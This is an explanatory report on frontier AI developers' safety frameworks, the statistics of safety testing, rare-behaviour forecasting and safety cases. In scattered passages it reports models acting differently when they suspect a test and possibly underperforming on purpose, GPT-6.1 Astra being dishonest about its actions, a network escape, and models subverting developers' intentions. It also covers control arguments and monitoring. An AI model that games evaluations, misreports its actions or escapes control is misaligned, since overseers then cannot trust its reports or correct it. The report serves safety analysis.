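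Anthropic now publishes recommendations for what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but says that it cannot commit to following them alone because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

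Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

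Neither commitment would apply if a competitor were three months behind and had poor safeguards, although this is the kind of race that makes a catastrophe most plausible. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice with the company. For models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its filters, access controls and other existing protections at least as strong as they are now, but it doesn't commit to delaying a model because of that danger.

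Anthropic's argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. If they would carry on anyway, a pause might achieve little and the company might lose its influence. But a company that pauses despite the harm to its own business also gives regulators and competitors a reason to act, and that effect disappears if everyone knows in advance that the company will keep up with its rivals. Any developer could also make the same argument at any time, because there is nearly always a competitor close behind.

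GovAI raises two concerns about the new version. The safety plans and risk reports that Anthropic now publishes make its work more transparent, but they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. Other developers might also cite the change to excuse weakening their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it wouldn't follow. If Anthropic wouldn't have kept the old pledge under pressure, the pledge always offered less assurance than its wording suggested.

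OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already allowed them to consider competitors' safeguards. OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then publicly announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and find that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind's conditions are looser. It may treat its security as adequate if its measures match those other companies apply to similar models, and it may count the weak safeguards on a competitor's public model as a reason its own release adds little risk. Such comparisons again raise the problem of measuring marginal risk against a changing baseline.

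Some revisions tighten the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That same month, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for dangerous misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to frontierrisk. When developers have loosened their rules, they have usually given a technical reason. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that a stolen model wasn't the most likely route to the harms in question. That may well be correct, but Anthropic assessed the argument itself and had the most to gain from a lower standard.

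Frequent changes also make it hard to hold a company to its commitments. Anthropic's log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four since May 2024. Some of these changes are sensible, since the technology changes quickly and a rule written in 2023 may be outdated. But anyone who relies on a commitment needs to know that it will still apply when it becomes hard to keep.

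Where laws now require developers to publish a framework, companies have tended to write a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also covers additional legal duties in separate documents. Keeping separate documents probably makes it easier for a company to drop practices that the law doesn't require than ones it has described to a regulator.

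### Judging the frameworks from outside

METR read the twelve policies and extracted the elements they share, starting with capability thresholds. The comparison shows that developers have converged on a similar structure, but it doesn't grade the policies. For example, two companies can both have a threshold for cyberattacks while one sets it far higher. METR also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company withdrew its pledge, so the comparison describes a stricter commitment than the one now in force.

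A policy's text can't show whether a company will keep it, so someone has to compare what the company promised with what it later did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a November 2026 blog post by thezvi, does this for one promise. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of independent assessors who work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Each gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment needs.

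That is a substantial amount of access, and thezvi welcomes it, but it isn't what Altman pledged. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the arrangement as support for a weaker commitment, a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for independent assessments of safety controls. The arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI may yet extend the access. One case is little evidence of how often developers keep their word, but it shows how a company can partly fulfil a promise and then measure itself against an easier one.

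Developers now argue that self-imposed rules aren't enough. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for common capability limits, and wants companies to have to prove that they have sufficient safeguards before a model exceeds one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December. OpenAI complains that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing its own training without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

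Its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The main measure would be perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

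## What testing can and cannot show

Developers' safety frameworks rely heavily on tests of a model's abilities and safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to support the earlier claim that fewer than one in 10,000 requests for working attack code get past its filters. It sends the system many such requests, and none succeeds. Whether this result supports the claim depends first on how many requests the developer sent.

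### How many clean tests a claim needs

Call the true failure rate p. One test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 100 requests would still get through 100 tests without a failure about 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence against that failure rate. By convention, testers claim 95% confidence once the run is so long that a system with failure rate p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

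(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is very close to −p, so n must be at least about 3/p.

A developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to rule out 1 in a million. Even 1 in a million may be too high, because a system used a billion times a day would then fail 1,000 times a day.

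| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 |

The 95% means only that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. If a company tested 20 systems that were all exactly at the limit, one would pass on average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the 95% from the probability that the claim is true.

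A single failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half. The run must now be long enough that a system failing at exactly the maximum allowed rate, p, would have only a 5% chance of failing once or not at all. That takes about 4.74/p tests, or about 47,400 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer stops at 30,000 tests with one failure, it can only claim a failure rate below about 1 in 6,300.

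It could run another 17,400 tests and hope for no more failures, but deciding this after the fact weakens the claim. A system that fails once in 10,000 requests could then pass with either no failures in 30,000 tests or one in 47,400, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The developer will probably also want to fix the cause of the failure, but the earlier tests will then have been run on a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures.

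### Lessons from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers knew long before today's AI chatbots that testing can't confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

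Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when a system rarely receives inputs in real life but testers can feed them in quickly. In their example, a system that gets one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Chatbots have a similar advantage because a developer can send requests to many copies at once, so 3 million tests may well be feasible.

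Judging the answers is harder. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an output often takes far longer than producing it, and someone has to establish whether a piece of attack code works. Developers can automate the checking, but if the checker misses half the failures, the lowest failure rate that a clean run can rule out doubles. After 30,000 apparently clean tests, the developer could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

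Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for some time without a failure. The observer should then give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without a failure. To give it even odds of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Finding and fixing faults through testing brings diminishing returns. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves rarer ones that are harder to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

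American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, a driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets at the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. It concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

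Aviation engineers use a shortcut to estimate the chance that several parts will all fail: they multiply the parts' failure rates. Butler and Finelli reject this shortcut for programs, because nobody can assume that programs fail independently. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

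Testing may not reveal that two programs tend to fail together. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail at once only once in 10 billion hours. If they actually do so once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000. A developer could make the same mistake with two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. Multiplying the rates gives 1 in a million, but a request disguised well enough to get past one filter will often get past the other too.

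### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as results come in. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed, so assessors have to invent some of the probabilities. When tests produce few or no failures, these invented probabilities can determine the estimated failure rate.

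Conservative Bayesian methods don't require the assessor to specify a full prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". The method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early formal version, reasoning that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim and will continue to depend on expert judgement.

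Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the developer's filters meet a target of one failure in a million, and wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000, because a system barely over the limit is the hardest to detect. The odds that the filters meet the target start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each test without a failure multiplies the odds by slightly more than one, so about 7,500 tests with no failures are enough, a quarter of the usual number. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs about 52,000.

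Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles. The usual method requires 275 million.

Under this method, no number of failure-free tests can justify a claim of 1 in 10 million if the assessor's only prior evidence concerns a target of 1 in a million.

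Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, so that figure needs good evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on fairly simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A frontier model has no equally simple part that guarantees safe behaviour, and many filters are themselves trained models. The developer's track record doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer who starts with no opinion, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. After five safe models in a row, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This applies only if the sixth model is similar to the others, but developers build frontier models to do things their predecessors couldn't.

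### Why real use can differ from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same, none of which is safe to assume for AI.

If a developer produces 30,000 tests by rewording 300 requests, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 tests would, and 300 clean tests rule out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian methods to driverless cars, allowing for possible links between tests. In some of its examples, confidence in the car can eventually approach certainty only because a few failures have occurred. A plausible explanation is that an unbroken run of passes might just mean the tests are all alike, whereas scattered failures suggest they aren't.

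Test results also depend on the mix of requests. Littlewood and Strigini write that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that different users of the same program can experience very different failure rates. A developer can draw its tests from past conversations, but people will later use the model in new ways.

Attackers create a bigger gap between testing and real use, because they look for failures instead of running into them by chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that requests a model nearly always refuses often have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. If that chance is 1%, someone who sends the same request 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Skilled attackers also learn from each refusal, and once they find a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it.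 A request that made up one in a million of the tests could then make up a noticeable share of real traffic.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death needs after a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the car needs none. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice the original 69 million. A developer who updates a chatbot every few weeks faces the same choice between repeating most of the tests and proving that the update did not make it less safe.

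Records from real use can fill some of these gaps if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. A log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions without showing how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. Assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even in a detailed log, a safe stop doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Similarly, when a filter blocks a chatbot's answer before anyone reads it, the developer can't count the block as a success without checking whether the answer would have done harm.

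### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They then used the highest of these probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

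The forecast depends on a pattern in the highest probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10^-6), and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10^-4). Multiplying the number of requests by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third, from -6 to -4. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460 (10^-2.67), and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60 (10^-1.78). In practice, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, apply logarithms twice to turn this pattern into a straight line, and extend the line.

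For the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

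A tenfold error matters a lot if the forecast is near the limit. If a developer forecasts 1 in 1,000, the true figure could easily be 1 in 100. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

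Jones and colleagues extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale too. Butler and Finelli would object that a model's accuracy in the range people can test does not prove it is accurate beyond that range, and the experiment does not answer this objection. The experiment also left out adaptive attackers and changes in what people ask, so even a good forecast applies only to more requests of the same kind.

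*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method called RARETRAP, which also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. The user first specifies how likely each possible prompt is, and the method then works towards rare behaviour through a series of progressively rarer events. The researchers found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where they tried both, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour. These methods are useful for finding a problem before release, but they are good evidence that a problem is absent only if their extrapolations are accurate.

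### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

A tester who sees a model write one working attack on a well-defended system knows that it can, but after a hundred failures the tester knows only that it didn't succeed with those prompts, tools and time limits. Developers often need to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because their frameworks don't require the strongest safeguards for such a model.

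Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. They might rewrite the prompts, supply better tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on similar tasks. Extra attempts alone can change the result. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. After 150 failures the tester can rule out a 2% success rate, but only for that set-up, because a different prompt might have raised the rate to 40%.

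Testers can also use software to search for prompts that trigger the behaviour. Jones and colleagues note that such a search might find behaviour so rare that it would never come up in practice, or miss common behaviour because it looked in the wrong place.

A developer tests a model for days or weeks before release, while users have months to discover better prompts and build new tools around it. The developer also has an incentive to limit elicitation, because the less effort its testers put into it, the safer the model looks. Even without cheating, a team can make a model look safer than it is by stopping its tests early.

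A negative result is much stronger evidence if the model failed an easier version of the task even with more help than any likely attacker could give it. Anyone who bases a safety case on a model's inability therefore has to show how hard the testers tried, as well as the model's score.

### When the model recognises the test

Elicitation becomes harder if the model can tell that it is in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025 and found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The models took fewer covert actions when they thought someone was testing them, which is evidence that this recognition affected their behaviour. Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise a test, because a model might do so without writing it down.

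Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it recognises the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Out of 30,000 clean tests, only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so they rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can rule out any failure rate in real use. The developer can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and it has no reliable way to find out.

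The same problem affects tests of ability. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would catch 95% of models that have it. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. But if half of the dangerous models would recognise the test and underperform, a clean result lowers it only to about 5.5%.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real conversations. This helps, but they then have to judge whether the model treats the tests as real. A test that the model fails is still informative, though perhaps less so if the scenario is obviously artificial and the model may have treated it as a game.

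### A careful trial with an unclear answer

The best way to test claims about what people can do with a model's help is to give people the model and measure how they perform. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

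The trial was unusually careful. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, and also with AI more than doubling it.

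The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would have taken roughly 630 participants, about four times as many.

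Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

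Tests on a computer produced a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This result and the laboratory trial's can both be right, because doing better on written problems doesn't mean someone can keep cells alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

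The laboratory trial also tested ordinary users rather than the most capable ones. Many had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for them to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and add that newer, specialised biology models make fewer errors. They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

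A developer that had decided to withhold any model that doubled a novice's chance of success couldn't have used the trial to decide whether to release these models. A developer willing to accept any increase below fivefold could have used it to support a release, but only for users like those in the trial and models from the middle of 2025.

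## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a decision

The virus trial could have supported a release under one developer's rules but not under another's, because a test result alone doesn't determine what the developer should do. Someone has to argue from the result to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. A safety case is the developer's written version of that argument, which other people can check for weak steps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a frontier system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so the developer needs a criterion for acceptable risk before it can make the argument.

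### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of AI safety cases by researchers in York (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After a fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, regulations from 1992 required each offshore operator to produce a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major dangers on its platform. Railway operators came under a similar duty in 1994. The Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for military equipment. Under its standard, each must be a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

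In these industries the regulator sets a goal, and the operator argues that its own installation meets it. A detailed rule, such as a minimum thickness for fire walls, is easier to check, but regulators can only write one if they know roughly what people will build. Safety cases are therefore attractive for AI, where designs change faster than rules. Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the operator. If an oil company can't make its argument, it can't run the platform, even if nobody has shown that the platform is dangerous. An AI developer faces that consequence only if a law or its own framework imposes it.

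### How to build a case

The author starts with a top claim and states its context: the version of the system, who will use it, for what and for how long. The author then divides the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. At every division, the author gives an argument for why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim above them. The author should also list the assumptions, which are statements the case relies on without proving.

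For an aircraft's control system, the sub-claims might cover its components, the processes that produced it and the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Dividing the main claim this way needs its own argument, because two components can each be safe and still interfere with each other. The possibility of such interference is a defeater, a reason to doubt a step in the case.

Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has one kind of box for each term in its name. In Goal Structuring Notation, the equivalents are goals, strategies and solutions, and there are also symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. A missing argument is easier to spot in a diagram than in 200 pages of prose, though neither notation makes the reasoning correct.

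Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why safety cases suit AI less well than aircraft. An aircraft's safety case stays mostly stable until the next design change. But when a business builds a product on another company's AI model, the model may change without notice, so the safety case describes a system that no longer exists. Many AI systems also do work that has no agreed right answer. Their developers then argue that the system is no worse than the method it replaced, which is weak reassurance if nobody ever showed that method was safe.

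### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the possible arguments that advanced AI is safe into four kinds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built on this work.

An inability argument is the claim that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it. It is the simplest kind of safety argument because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions or the safeguards around it. In 2026 it still works for weaker models and for some dangers, but no longer for cyberattacks with the most capable models. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, for example, so it can't argue that the model is incapable of catastrophic cyberattacks.

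In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model might try to cause harm and argues that the safeguards would prevent it. Developers can already make such arguments, and OpenAI relies heavily on them during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". (Alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend.) The summer's break-in and the network escape in September show that these arguments can fail.

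A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do harm but won't. The agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research gives an idea of what the sub-claims might look like. As thezvi reports, Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers' intentions:

- Training didn't give the models an incentive to do so.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
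- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the one about detection, because having no known attempts is weak evidence if staff wouldn't have noticed one. The claim about tests depends on the models not recognising that they are being tested. Even if all four claims are true, a model could behave differently in a situation that didn't come up in testing or internal use at OpenAI.

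Trust in one model also doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about the actions it had taken (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A developer therefore can't yet base a safety case for a highly capable model on trustworthiness alone, though it can use evidence of trustworthiness to support other arguments.

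In a deference argument, the developer relies on an already trusted AI system's judgment that the new system is safe. This might become necessary if AI work grows too complicated for people to check. It isn't usable in 2026, because someone would first have to establish that the trusted system deserves that trust. Developers do use AI models as safeguards to flag other models' suspicious actions, but staff can check those alerts. Accepting a model's judgment that a whole system is safe would require much more trust.

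Most real safety cases will combine these arguments. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and gives alignment more weight as a model gains wider access. This shift is probably unavoidable, because customers have little use for a model with no access to the outside world. But it means that alignment, the least mature of these arguments, matters most once the public has the model.

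### A worked example: serious cyber harm

Goemans and colleagues (2024), working with the UK institute, published a template for arguing that a model can't do serious cyber harm. The developer first identifies the ways a model could cause such harm, called threat models or risk models. For each one, it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for a real attack. It then decides how to run these tests and connects the results to the top claim.

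The following invented case uses those steps. The top claim is that version 4 of a model won't enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion in the six months after release. As context, the developer states that customers can use the model only through the developer's service and can't download it or train it further.

| Threat model | Proxy task | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| A novice uses the model to carry out an attack that normally takes an expert | Novices, with or without the model, try to break into a practice network | 1 of 60 succeeds with the model, and 1 of 60 without it |
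| An expert uses the model to find unknown software flaws much faster | The model looks for flaws that specialists have found but not yet made public | It finds 2 of 80, both simple |
| The model carries out an entire attack by itself | The model tries to take over a small practice network without help | No success in 300 attempts |

The developer concludes that the model is too weak to do serious harm. That conclusion depends on five premises:

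1. The three threat models cover every realistic route to serious harm.
2. The proxy tasks are easier than real attacks, so a model that can't help with a proxy task can't help with the attack.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
4. The model does badly at the proxy tasks, as the results indicate.
5. The context stays the same for six months.

A reviewer could raise a defeater against each premise. For the first, the reviewer could point out that attackers often trick an employee into handing over a password, and that none of the three threat models covers an AI model that writes the messages used to do this. The developer could answer by adding a fourth threat model and testing for it.

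The second premise may be false because attackers can choose their targets. In the test, the model had to break into one particular network. A real attacker can try thousands and needs only the worst-defended one, so the real task may be easier than the proxy. To support this premise, the developer would have to test the model on many networks, including badly maintained ones.

If a second team gave the model better tools and it succeeded in 5% of attempts, that would disprove the third premise. Other defeaters weaken the support for a premise without showing that it is false. For example, the reviewer might discover that the scoring program missed some successes, which would leave the fourth premise uncertain until someone ran the tests again. The number of attempts also matters, because 300 failures can't rule out a success rate below about 1%. A thief who copied the model could ignore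 every restriction on customers, which counts against the fifth premise.

The developer can answer a defeater with evidence, narrow the top claim to avoid it, or record it as a doubt that the decision-maker has to accept. For example, the developer could narrow the claim to attacks the model carries out alone, but the claim would then not cover how much the model helps human attackers.

Feakins and colleagues find a gap in the published template. The claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Leaving out the second premise of the invented case would create the same gap. The reader would see 300 failures on a practice network, with no stated reason to think the result applies to real ones.

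As models improve, they start to succeed at the proxy tasks, so the fourth premise fails first. The case ought to fail this way, because if the tasks really are easier than an attack, the developer learns that the case no longer holds before the model is dangerous. The developer can then devise harder tasks, but each new set is closer to a real attack and leaves a smaller safety margin, which weakens the second premise. The third premise is more worrying because it can fail without any sign, for instance if a dangerous model underperforms in the tests.

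### How doubt adds up

Suppose the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five premises. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The doubts may well be related, since a careless team could make several mistakes at once. But however they are related, the chance that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5 × 5%, or 25%. The probability that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. That probability could be as high as 95%, if the premises are either all true or all false. To guarantee 95% in every case, the reviewers would need to be 99% sure of each premise.

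This is the probability that the argument works, not that the model is safe, but it matters a great deal when a framework accepts only a tiny risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument works and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. With a 77% chance that the argument works, the overall risk is about 1 in 440 a year, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer would do better to check the argument's premises than to lower the 1 in 100,000 estimate, which would hardly change the total.

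A second line of argument can help. If the developer also argues separately that its safeguards would prevent an attack, and that argument also has a 77% chance of holding, the chance that at least one of the two holds is about 95%, provided they are independent. They usually aren't. If both depend on the testers having brought out the model's full ability, the chance falls to about 92%, and it can never exceed the 95% probability that this shared premise is true.

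Calculations like these have encouraged researchers to seek a confidence score for a whole safety case. Some assign a probability to each premise and combine the probabilities in a statistical model that allows for links between premises. Others count how many known defeaters the case's authors have resolved. Graydon and Holloway (2017), two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence and showed that they could give implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible result, and hadn't tested them in experiments or against past cases.

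The scepticism is well founded. The 95% for each premise is usually somebody's judgement, and multiplication doesn't make it more accurate. A score based on the share of doubts resolved would be 90% for a case that resolved nine trivial doubts and left one decisive doubt open. Multiplication can also favour vague arguments. If the premises are independent, an author who lists 20 at 95% each gets a combined figure of 36%, while one who combines the same reasoning into two premises at 95% each gets 90%.

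Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a cyber inability case. They found the numbers hard to produce, but producing them improved the case, and such numbers seem most useful for that purpose. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure of each of four premises but only 70% sure of a fifth, that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Their combined confidence is 57% if the doubts are independent, and the developer knows to focus its next month of testing on the fifth premise. The combined figure depends too much on guesses to be the basis for a release decision.

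### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

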